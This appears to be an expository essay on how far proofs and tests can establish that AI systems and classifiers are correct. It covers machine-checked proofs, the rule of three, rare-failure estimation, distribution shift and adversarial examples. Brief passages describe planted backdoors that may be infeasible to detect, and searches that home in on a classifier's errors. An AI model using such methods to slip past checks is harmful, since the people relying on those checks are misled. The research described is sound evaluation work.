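In mathematics, the checking can be done by a *proof assistant*, a program for writing proofs as computer code. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects every step. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean.

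The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
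4. Several proof checkers accept the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems use.

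Claude's error rate on mathematical problems doesn't affect this check. The model could have been wrong a thousand times on the way, and the final proof would be just as good. The checkers can also verify the proof without anyone understanding it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen unproved assumptions, which readers would have to take from the Lean code.

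### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs about software can cover every input in a stated range. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by *fuzzing*, or running code on huge numbers of generated inputs and looking for crashes. Because fuzzing only samples the possible inputs, it can miss a rare one that causes a crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to turn such tests into proofs. Work of this kind has historically taken experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

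*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) presents proofs about 239 test programs built from 123 libraries. They show that each compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Nobody will read 180 million lines of proofs, but the kernel of another proof assistant, Rocq, checked them.

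Claude did not succeed with every program, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets Claude could not prove. In other cases, Claude found and patched bugs, so the theorem is about the repaired code.

The guarantee does not cover an input of 65 MB, or parts of a library that the test programs don't use. The proofs model each program as running in a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they assume that a description of how Linux behaves is correct. A program can also satisfy the theorem and still give wrong results, for example by decoding an image into the wrong picture without crashing.

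### Getting the specification right

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does.

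Errors of this kind are common. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), a news article, reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark on which models write programs and prove them correct. They judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of 161 entries, although CLEVER's creators had accepted every one. Some of these are disputes about how to read an ambiguous description, but the ambiguity is itself a problem because a proof covers only one reading.

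The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case. It is a short statement about objects that mathematicians have defined precisely for more than a century. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported on a formal version of it before the proof existed, so nobody could adjust the statement to suit the proof. Few programs have a specification like that. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing what to prove and how to model the system is becoming the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the CLEVER audit supports their argument.

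When only people's labels determine the right answer, as with spam or cat pictures, a checker has no specification to test the classifier's answers against. A developer can still make the classifier abstain, but then someone has to handle the inputs it doesn't answer. A filter that handles a billion messages and withholds 1% of its verdicts leaves 10 million messages for people to sort.

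## Can a clean test record show that a model is right everywhere?

When no program can check each of a classifier's answers, the main evidence about it is its record on labelled tests, and even a perfect record does not rule out mistakes. The flawed spam filter, which gets 1% of emails wrong, would have a 5% chance of a perfect score on 300 test emails.

If a classifier makes no errors on n independent test inputs, a tester can put its error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. For 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.03%. The rule works because a classifier with error rate ε gets all n inputs right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 5% when ε = 3/n (because e⁻³ is about 0.05).

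The 95% means that a classifier with an error rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The probability that this classifier's error rate is below 3/n may differ from 95%, because it also depends on which error rates were plausible before the tests. The rule assumes that the tester chose the classifier before seeing its results. If a company tests 100 classifiers that all have an error rate of 3/n, about five will have clean records, and the company may well release one of them.

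The upper bound on the model's error rate stays above zero however many tests it passes. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without an error. A fast model might process that many inputs in a few weeks, but someone also has to supply a correct label for each one.

### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before machine learning became common. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that computer systems that control dangerous machinery typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands.

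Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a similar requirement, stated per hour of operation, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot measure reliability at this level. Having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote doesn't solve the problem, because calculating the reliability of the vote requires assuming that the versions fail independently. Confirming that assumption would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

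Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an engineer starts with very vague beliefs about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another u hours without failing is t/(t + u). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failing, but only about one chance in 115,000 of doing so for another billion hours.

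Stronger prior beliefs can raise these figures, but the figures then depend mostly on those beliefs, not on the test. An engineer who wants to show an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must already believe, before the test, that there is an even chance of 999,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the missing confidence must come from a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because training produces a network's inner workings by experiment and leaves them opaque. They prefer to put simpler, well-understood components around the network to guard against its mistakes.

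### The next case and every case

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones. If all error rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before testing, then after n clean tests the next case will be clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 10,000 clean tests, that probability is 99.99%.

The same assumption gives a very different answer for all cases together. Suppose there are N = 2³⁰ possible inputs, about a billion, and the tester draws n of them at random without repeats.

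1. Before the tests, every number of errors from 0 to N is equally probable, so "no errors at all" has probability 1/(N + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, every number of errors in the sample from 0 to n is equally probable, so a clean sample has probability 1/(n + 1).
3. A classifier with no errors always produces a clean sample. Bayes' rule therefore gives it the probability (n + 1)/(N + 1) after a clean sample.

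For n = 10,000, the probability of no errors at all is about 9 in a million. The tester can be almost certain that the classifier will get the next input right and still be almost certain that it is wrong somewhere. Raising the probability of no errors to one half would require testing half of all the inputs.

The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this result in 1918. A starker version held in the inductive logic that Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950, where no finite amount of evidence could raise the probability of a general law above zero in a universe with infinitely many cases. Carnap replied that people rarely need the law itself. An engineer who relies on a law of physics to build a bridge needs it to hold only for that bridge, and Carnap's system could give a high probability to the next instance. His reply also applies to someone who needs only a classifier's next answer, but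 it doesn't support strong prediction, which is a claim about every input.

### Giving the general law a chance

The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys took the result as a reason to reject Laplace's starting point. Spreading probability evenly over all error rates gives an error rate of exactly zero almost no chance from the outset. Scientists take general laws seriously, so Jeffreys gave the law itself a substantial prior probability, an approach he first developed with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch.

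Suppose we give a prior probability of one half to the classifier never being wrong, and spread the other half evenly over all error rates, as before. A classifier that is never wrong is certain to pass all n tests. Under the even spread, the probability of passing them all is 1/(n + 1). After 10,000 clean tests, the odds in favour of "never wrong" are therefore 10,001 to 1. The table compares the two priors.

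| Further cases, after 10,000 clean tests | Probability that all are clean (Laplace) | Probability that all are clean (Jeffreys) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.999999% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.995% |
| 1 million | 1% | 99.99% |
| All remaining inputs out of 2³⁰ | 0.0009% | 99.99% |

The evidence is the same in both columns, so the difference in the last row comes entirely from the prior. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the standard Bayesian position is that nobody can justify a prior absolutely.

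Giving some prior probability to every pattern that a computer could generate doesn't remove the need to choose, because no computable method can learn all of those patterns. Sterkenburg explains this using an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Carnap. For any computable method of predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a computer can generate a sequence that the method never learns to predict. At each step, the computer calculates the method's probabilities and adds a digit that got at most one half. So a tester who gives "never wrong" a high prior needs a reason that comes from the case at hand.

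### Near-misses

Jeffreys's answer also depends on how the other half of the probability is spread across possible error rates. An even spread puts 99% of that half on error rates above 1%, which a few hundred clean tests would make very improbable, and only a millionth of it on error rates below one in a million. This spread is hard to defend for a trained network, because training removes the common mistakes first and tends to leave rare ones.

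Suppose that, before testing, a classifier is equally likely to be never wrong or wrong once in a billion cases. If it is wrong once in a billion cases, it still passes 10,000 random tests with probability 0.99999. A clean record therefore favours "never wrong" by a likelihood ratio of only 1.00001, which raises its probability from 50% to 50.00025%. A ratio of 20 would take about 3 billion clean tests, as many as the rule of three requires for an upper bound of one in a billion on the error rate.

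Near-misses do much less damage to forecasts. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo used this in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), which combines a prior probability P that a program has no faults with worst-case assumptions about everything else. If a faulty program has a probability x of passing n tests, then after n clean tests the probability of n more clean cases is

(P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x).

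The engineer doesn't know x, and so uses the value that makes this probability smallest. With P = 50%, the worst case is x = 0.41, which gives a probability of 83%. With P = 10%, the worst case gives 48%. A program that fails once in a billion demands isn't the worst case, because it will very probably get through the next 10,000 demands as well. A 50% belief in perfection is therefore quite useful to someone who needs the next 10,000 answers to be right, even if the tests barely strengthen it. But it gives someone who needs every answer to be right only 50% confidence.

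### One extra gate

The number of near-misses depends on which functions the classifier could have been. Artur Back de Luca and Kimon Fountoulakis of the University of Waterloo study this question in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026). A *certificate* for a target is a set of labelled examples that rules out every function in a class except the target. In György and colleagues' comparison example, a single tie is a certificate if the class contains only the two rules.

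Small certificates also exist for larger classes. Suppose the dictionary has 100 words, the class contains only conjunctions, and the target rule is that an email is spam if it contains both "free" and "prize". Four emails are enough to identify this rule. Two are spam, one with only those two words and one with all 100, and they show that no other word matters. The other two are not spam. One has "prize" but not "free", and the other has "free" but not "prize", which shows that both words are necessary.

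This no longer works if the class also contains functions with isolated exceptions. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove it with a simple counting argument:

1. Choose t of the input bits. They can take 2ᵗ patterns, which divide all inputs into 2ᵗ blocks.
2. Suppose that for each block the class contains a "deceiver", a function that agrees with the target outside the block and is wrong somewhere inside it.
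3. Every labelled example lies in exactly one block, so it can rule out at most one deceiver.
4. Any set of fewer than 2ᵗ examples therefore leaves at least one deceiver, and it isn't a certificate.

The rest of the proof shows that one threshold gate is enough to build a deceiver. A threshold gate multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. For the three-word spam filter, a gate with a threshold of 2 can add 1 for "free", add 1 for "invoice" and subtract 1 for "prize". It then outputs 1 only for emails with "free" and "invoice" but not "prize". If this gate feeds into the output gate with a large enough weight, it overrides the other inputs, and the filter labels that one string "spam" while treating the other seven correctly. A similar gate exists for each of the eight strings, so a certificate has to include all eight.

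The theorem covers every function that a threshold circuit with s gates can compute within a fixed number of layers (at least two). Once the class allows one more gate, with no more layers, a certificate for the function must include every possible input, which means 2ⁿ examples for n input bits. For example, take the function that outputs "yes" when exactly one of 100 bits is 1 or all of them are. It has a certificate of 5,152 examples among circuits with two gates, but needs all 2¹⁰⁰ among circuits with three. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same lower bound for a simplified kind of transformer, once the class allows one more attention head and six more numbers in the vector that the network keeps for each position.

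Certification remains impractical even if we accept a few mistakes. Certifying that a classifier with 100-bit inputs makes at most a million mistakes still takes at least 2⁷⁹ examples, or about 6 × 10²³. The PAC bound shows that far fewer examples are enough to certify an error rate below 1% under the uniform distribution, but that rate still allows about 10²⁸ mistakes.

A sensible prior should favour the target over the deceivers because they are more complicated, but the preference is weaker than one might think. Suppose each extra bit in a function's description halves its prior probability, and consider the deceivers that differ from the target on a single 100-bit input. Naming that input takes about 100 bits, which alone makes each deceiver 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than the target, but there are also 2¹⁰⁰ such deceivers, so the two factors cancel. The target is still favoured because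 a deceiver's description must also include the exception mechanism itself. If that takes 20 bits, the target is about a million times more probable than all the single-input deceivers together. This strong preference comes from the prior, and ten thousand clean tests add almost nothing to it because they rule out only 10,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ deceivers.

The theorem is about whole classes of functions, and its deceivers are built by hand, so training may rarely or never produce them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis examined what training produces in one case, but they leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier in practice.

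### Faulty models that passed their checks

Researchers trained small transformers, with about 205,000 parameters each, to recognise correct binary addition. Each input consists of two numbers and a proposed sum, and the model should accept it only if the sum is right. During training, the models also received the correct digits and carries at each step, which makes the task easier to learn.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis counted a model as finished only when it made no mistakes on two fixed checks, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. Each check contained up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For each pair, the model had to accept the correct sum and reject every version of it with one bit changed. They then tested 150 finished models at each of three sizes on held-out pairs.

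| Length of the two numbers | Held-out examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors per faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The faulty models rarely made the same errors. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models were wrong on the same held-out example, so a tester who already knew where the errors were would need ten examples to expose all ten models. A tester who draws examples at random needs 3,010,601, or 96% of the held-out set, for a 95% chance of doing so. The number is this high mainly because one model had only one error, and a random sample has a 95% chance of including that example only if it covers 95% of the set.

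Knowing something about the task can reduce the number of tests needed, but the smaller set can still miss a faulty model. Many errors involved changes to the three highest bits of the sum. At 10 bits, testing only those changes and the correct sums reduces the number of examples by two thirds and still covers 65 of the 72 examples that at least one model got wrong. But at 12 bits, one faulty model had no errors of this kind, so even running every such test would not have exposed it.

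These results agree well with the rule of three. At 10 bits, the validation check used 240,000 examples, so if they were independent, a clean pass would put the error rate below about 12.5 in a million. The worst of the ten faulty models made 29 errors on the held-out examples, or about 9 in a million. The weak prediction that the checks supported, that errors would be rare, was therefore true of all ten models, even though none was right on every input, as the strong prediction required.

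The experiment also gives some support to the idea that training favours correct functions, since 140 of the 150 models at 10 bits made no held-out errors. But that number fell from 149 at 8 bits to 106 at 12 bits. The models with no held-out errors may still make errors elsewhere, because the held-out set at 10 bits covers only about 0.15% of the 2³¹ possible inputs. For addition, correct labels are easy to get and a tester could try all 2³¹ inputs, but for most tasks correct labels are harder to get and a tester can't try every input.

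### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

A tester who can't show that the error rate is zero can still try to estimate how small it is. Ordinary sampling is little help because, with 10,000 samples, failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ both almost always produce zero failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several alternatives to ordinary sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

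The most successful method was *importance sampling*, in which the tester draws inputs from a distribution where the failure is common and corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when 30 particular input bits are all 1, which happens about once in a billion uniformly random inputs. If the tester makes each of those bits 1 with probability 0.9, the model fails on about 4% of samples. The tester then weights each failure by (0.5/0.9)³⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸, to correct for having made it more common. Multiplying 4% by this weight gives the correct failure rate of about one in a billion.

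It is hard to know which parts of the input to change. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random text would make a particular word or word fragment the top choice of language models with one to four layers. To find inputs that would do this, they used gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and measuring them took about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of text. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which used these gradients, came closest to the true values. A second approach, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

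Importance sampling depends on finding failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, so the search fails, even though the probability of that output is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this problem also arises with ordinary models. On the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, but fitting the adjustment required the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, just as nine successive steps, each with probability 1/10, give a probability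 of one in a billion. It was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better kind of error for a safety test.

Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, it can answer the same request safely many times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and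 their method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used small sets of requests to forecast the worst case in much larger ones. With samples of 900 requests, the researchers forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. Across all misuse settings, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that later requests come from the same source as the sample.

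*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of much rarer events, down to 10⁻⁹. Its method adjusts the model's weights until the failure becomes common, samples from the altered model and corrects for the change. Among the events whose true probabilities were easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for those with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting the computation used to adjust the weights. In tests on the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Estimates this imprecise can still distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million.

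Yang and colleagues point out that the altered model may produce the failure in some of the ways the original model can but hardly ever in others. The estimate is then likely to be too low. The samples can still look consistent because the missing cases don't appear among them, which is similar to the original problem with clean tests.

It may be possible to avoid sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a method that starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and approximates how each layer of a network transforms it. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event whose probability was being estimated became rarer. So far, Wu and colleagues have shown this mainly for simple networks with random, untrained weights and inputs drawn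 from a bell curve. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the contents of a mailbox.

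## Are the inputs drawn at random or chosen?

A test measures how often a classifier is wrong on inputs that arise the same way as the test inputs. It may be wrong far more often on other inputs, as the three-word spam filter is at the company that runs prize draws.

There is a simple limit on how far the error rate can rise. Suppose no input is more than r times as probable in use as it was in testing. Each input that the classifier gets wrong then counts for at most r times as much, so

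error rate in use ≤ r × error rate in testing.

Emails with "prize" but not "free" are 40 times as common at the prize-draw company, and the filter's error rate there is exactly 40 times as high. But the limit is useful only if somebody knows r. If inputs that could not have occurred in testing occur in use, no value of r is large enough, and the inequality gives no limit.

### A change of population

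In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained networks to recognise crop diseases in photographs of leaves, mostly taken under controlled conditions against clean backgrounds. The most accurate network, MobileNetV2, was right on 99.77% of 8,146 test photographs of the same kind, but on only 28.57% of 252 photographs from the field. Two other networks fell from 99.67% to 26.98% and from 98.88% to 13.10%.

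The field sample is small, but a 95% interval for MobileNetV2's accuracy in the field is still only about 23% to 34%. The laboratory figure was also accurate, but only for laboratory photographs. Heat maps of the parts of a photograph that influenced the networks mostly highlighted the background, even when the answer was right. More laboratory tests would probably not have exposed this weakness, because relying on the background works on laboratory photographs.

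Field photographs may simply be harder to classify, and *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) helps separate this effect from the change of source. It reports F1 scores averaged over 65 combinations of crop and disease, where 100 is perfect. A network trained only on laboratory photographs scored 96.7 on laboratory photographs and 4.3 on field photographs. The same type of network scored 73.2 on field photographs when trained only on field photographs. So field photographs are harder, but most of the drop came from the change of source. Training on both kinds gave 97.2 in the laboratory and 69.9 in the field, so collecting data from the new population helps a great deal when developers know which population to expect.

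Medical classifiers show similar drops. A chest X-ray model in *NeuroPlast*, trained on children in Guangzhou, had an accuracy of 97.9% on that group and 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. On the new images it still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases but cleared only 59.4% of healthy patients, so a positive verdict multiplied the odds of pneumonia by only about 2.4. Its scores still ranked a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one about 95% of the time, which suggests a new cut-off could recover much of the loss. The drop was more dangerous for a skin-cancer model moved from Vienna to Barcelona, whose detection rate for melanoma fell from an already low 45.2% to 18.6%.

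Inputs can also change while a classifier stays in one place. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. All four performed worse than they had in validation, although nobody had altered the models. The declines were more closely associated with changes in which data were available and when than with changes in the patients. Calibration often got worse before the systems' ability to rank patients did.

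How well developers can correct for a change depends on what has changed. If only the base rate changes, they can adjust for it, but the classifier may then leave many inputs unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a classifier of user requests that answers only when it is confident enough. When 30% of requests were of a kind it wasn't built for, only 75.3% of its answers were right. An exact correction raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests.

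Correction is harder when the labels change for the same inputs, for instance if a mailbox owner starts to consider a newsletter spam. The incoming emails look the same as before, so only new labels can reveal the change. In one test from *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 monitoring probes detected a small change of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

### Searching for inputs that pass

A user can also change the distribution by searching for inputs that the classifier approves. Suppose a chemist screens candidate drugs, of which one in a million is good. The classifier approves every good candidate and one in every 1,000 bad candidates, so its error rate on random candidates is 0.1%. Out of a billion candidates, it approves 1,000 good ones and about a million bad ones. The chemist looks only at the approved candidates, and about 99.9% of those are bad.

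This is the effect of a low base rate, and Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the general formula. If a fraction α of candidates are good, and the classifier approves all of those and a fraction ε of the bad ones, the bad share of approved candidates is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

To get this share down to 1%, the chemist would need an ε of about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 300 million tests on bad candidates without a single approval.

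If the candidates are drawn at random, screening more of them produces more approvals, but the share of approved candidates that are bad stays the same. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about language models that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of tests. More attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. When the paper penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even assuming that attempts took no compute.

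A long search can also be a sign that the accepted solution is bad. Rao and colleagues had human experts check mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions accepted within two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. A problem that takes a model many attempts is probably hard for it, so good solutions are rare and bad ones make up a larger share of those the checker accepts.

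The share of approved candidates that are bad rises further when the search can concentrate on the classifier's errors. Suppose a search program uses each verdict to focus on the kinds of candidate that the classifier tends to approve. It may reach a set of candidates in which the classifier approves half of the bad ones. If good candidates are still one in a million, bad approvals outnumber good ones by about 500,000 to 1, compared with 1,000 to 1 before, even though the classifier has not changed.

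Choosing the candidate with the highest score can have the same effect. Suppose every good candidate scores 10, and one bad candidate in a billion scores above 10. Ten million candidates will include about ten good ones, and there is a 99% chance that no bad one scores higher, so the top candidate is almost certainly good. Ten billion candidates will include about ten bad ones that outscore every good one, so the top candidate is almost certainly bad.

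Drug researchers have found evidence of both effects. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that larger libraries of molecules give better scores but also contain more false hits that score well because of flaws in the scoring. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites studies in which larger libraries led to higher success rates in laboratory experiments. Both findings can be true, because a larger search can help overall even if some of the extra hits are false.

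A checker that never approves a bad candidate, such as a proof assistant, avoids the problem. With ε = 0, the formula gives a bad share of zero however strong the search is.

### Inputs chosen to cause mistakes

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers call these altered images *adversarial examples*. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which adds them to the training data.

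Adversarial training has helped, but a large gap remains between ordinary and worst-case accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from a standard leaderboard. The table shows the most robust model on each of two image collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). The attacker may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most the amount shown.

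| Collection | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On both collections, about a fifth of the images that the robust model classifies correctly have a nearly identical version that it gets wrong. The robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images than the best models without this training. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later ones may do better. But the figures come from a fixed set of attacks, and a stronger attack could find more errors. Only a proof, known as certified robustness, can rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

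Outside the laboratory, deliberate deception often coincides with a change of population. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 638 genuine photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims. One detector had an average accuracy of 95.00% on eight earlier collections but only 60.55% on this one. These figures give fake and genuine images equal weight, so a coin flip would score 50%. The people who made the fakes wanted to convince other people and may not have had detectors in mind.

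The detector flagged 22.8% of the fakes and 1.7% of the genuine photographs. A verdict of "fake" therefore multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by about 13, which is strong evidence, but a verdict of "real" lowers them by only about a fifth. Checking with a second detector often doesn't help, because for 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the 24 systems tested gave the wrong verdict.

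Whoever trains a model can also plant rare errors in it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work showing that finding these errors can be computationally infeasible.

### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

Some guarantees don't assume that inputs are drawn from a distribution. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes how Nick Littlestone studied learning as a game in the 1980s. An adversary fixes a target function from a known class H. In each round, the adversary picks an input, the learner predicts its label, and the learner then sees the true label. The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible over the whole game.

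The *halving algorithm* is a simple way to play:

1. Start with every function in H.
2. For each input, predict the label that most of the remaining functions give.
3. When the true label arrives, discard every function that got it wrong.

If the prediction was a mistake, at least half of the remaining functions were wrong, so step 3 removes at least half of them. The algorithm never discards the target, so at least one function always remains. After k mistakes, at most |H|/2ᵏ functions remain, so |H|/2ᵏ must be at least 1, and k can be at most log₂|H|. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) contains a short version of this proof.

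With 2¹⁰⁰ functions, the algorithm makes at most 100 mistakes on any sequence of inputs, regardless of its length or who chooses it. In György and colleagues' comparison example, where the only question is whether the rule is "at least" or "greater than", it makes at most one mistake. The two rules differ only on ties, which may not appear in 563 trillion random draws but which an adversary can present immediately.

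The three-word spam filter has 27 possible conjunctions, so the algorithm makes at most four mistakes. The table shows one possible game in which the true rule is "free" and "prize". The algorithm answers "spam" when the vote is tied.

| Words in the email | Rules left | Rules that give "spam" | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize, invoice | 27 | 8 | not spam | spam |
| free, prize | 8 | 4 | spam | spam |
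| prize | 4 | 2 | spam | not spam |
| free | 2 | 1 | spam | not spam |

After three mistakes, only the true rule is left, and the algorithm makes no more.

The guarantee does not determine when the mistakes will come. If nobody sends an email with "free" but not "prize" for ten years, the third mistake comes after ten years. A learner with a limit of 100 mistakes can be right a billion times in a row and then be wrong on an input where a mistake does serious harm. The learner could abstain whenever the remaining functions disagree, but it might then abstain very often.

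The learner also has to receive the true labels and keep learning from them. A classifier that stays fixed after training has no limit on its mistakes, because it can get the same input wrong every time it appears. Nobody can poll 2¹⁰⁰ functions one by one, although some classes have shortcuts.

For some classes, the best possible limit on mistakes is much lower than log₂|H|. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) reports Littlestone's result that this limit equals the number of mistakes an adversary can force on every learner, now called the *Littlestone dimension*. If only one unknown 100-bit string has the property, log₂|H| is 100, but the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake.

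Learning a threshold can be much harder when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose the property holds when a number is above an unknown threshold, and there are about a billion possible thresholds. The adversary can always ask about the middle of the remaining range and declare the learner's answer wrong, which forces about 30 mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, the adversary can keep halving the range forever and force a mistake in every round. When the inputs are random, a learner can avoid all mistakes by abstaining whenever it is unsure, and it rarely has to abstain.

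The limit on mistakes also depends on the target being in H. If it isn't, a learner can be guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best function in H. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) reports that no algorithm can guarantee an expected number of mistakes less than √(dT/8) above the best function's total over T inputs, where d is the Littlestone dimension. For d = 100 and a million inputs, that is about 3,500 extra mistakes.

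### Is the worst case too strict?

Defenders of the statistical view can reply that many classifiers face no adversary. For example, nobody alters diseased leaves to fool the classifier on a farmer's phone. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, write that a worst-case adversary "may be too strong and unnatural", especially when inputs have many dimensions. They study a "lazy" adversary, who chooses a set of possible changes and a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

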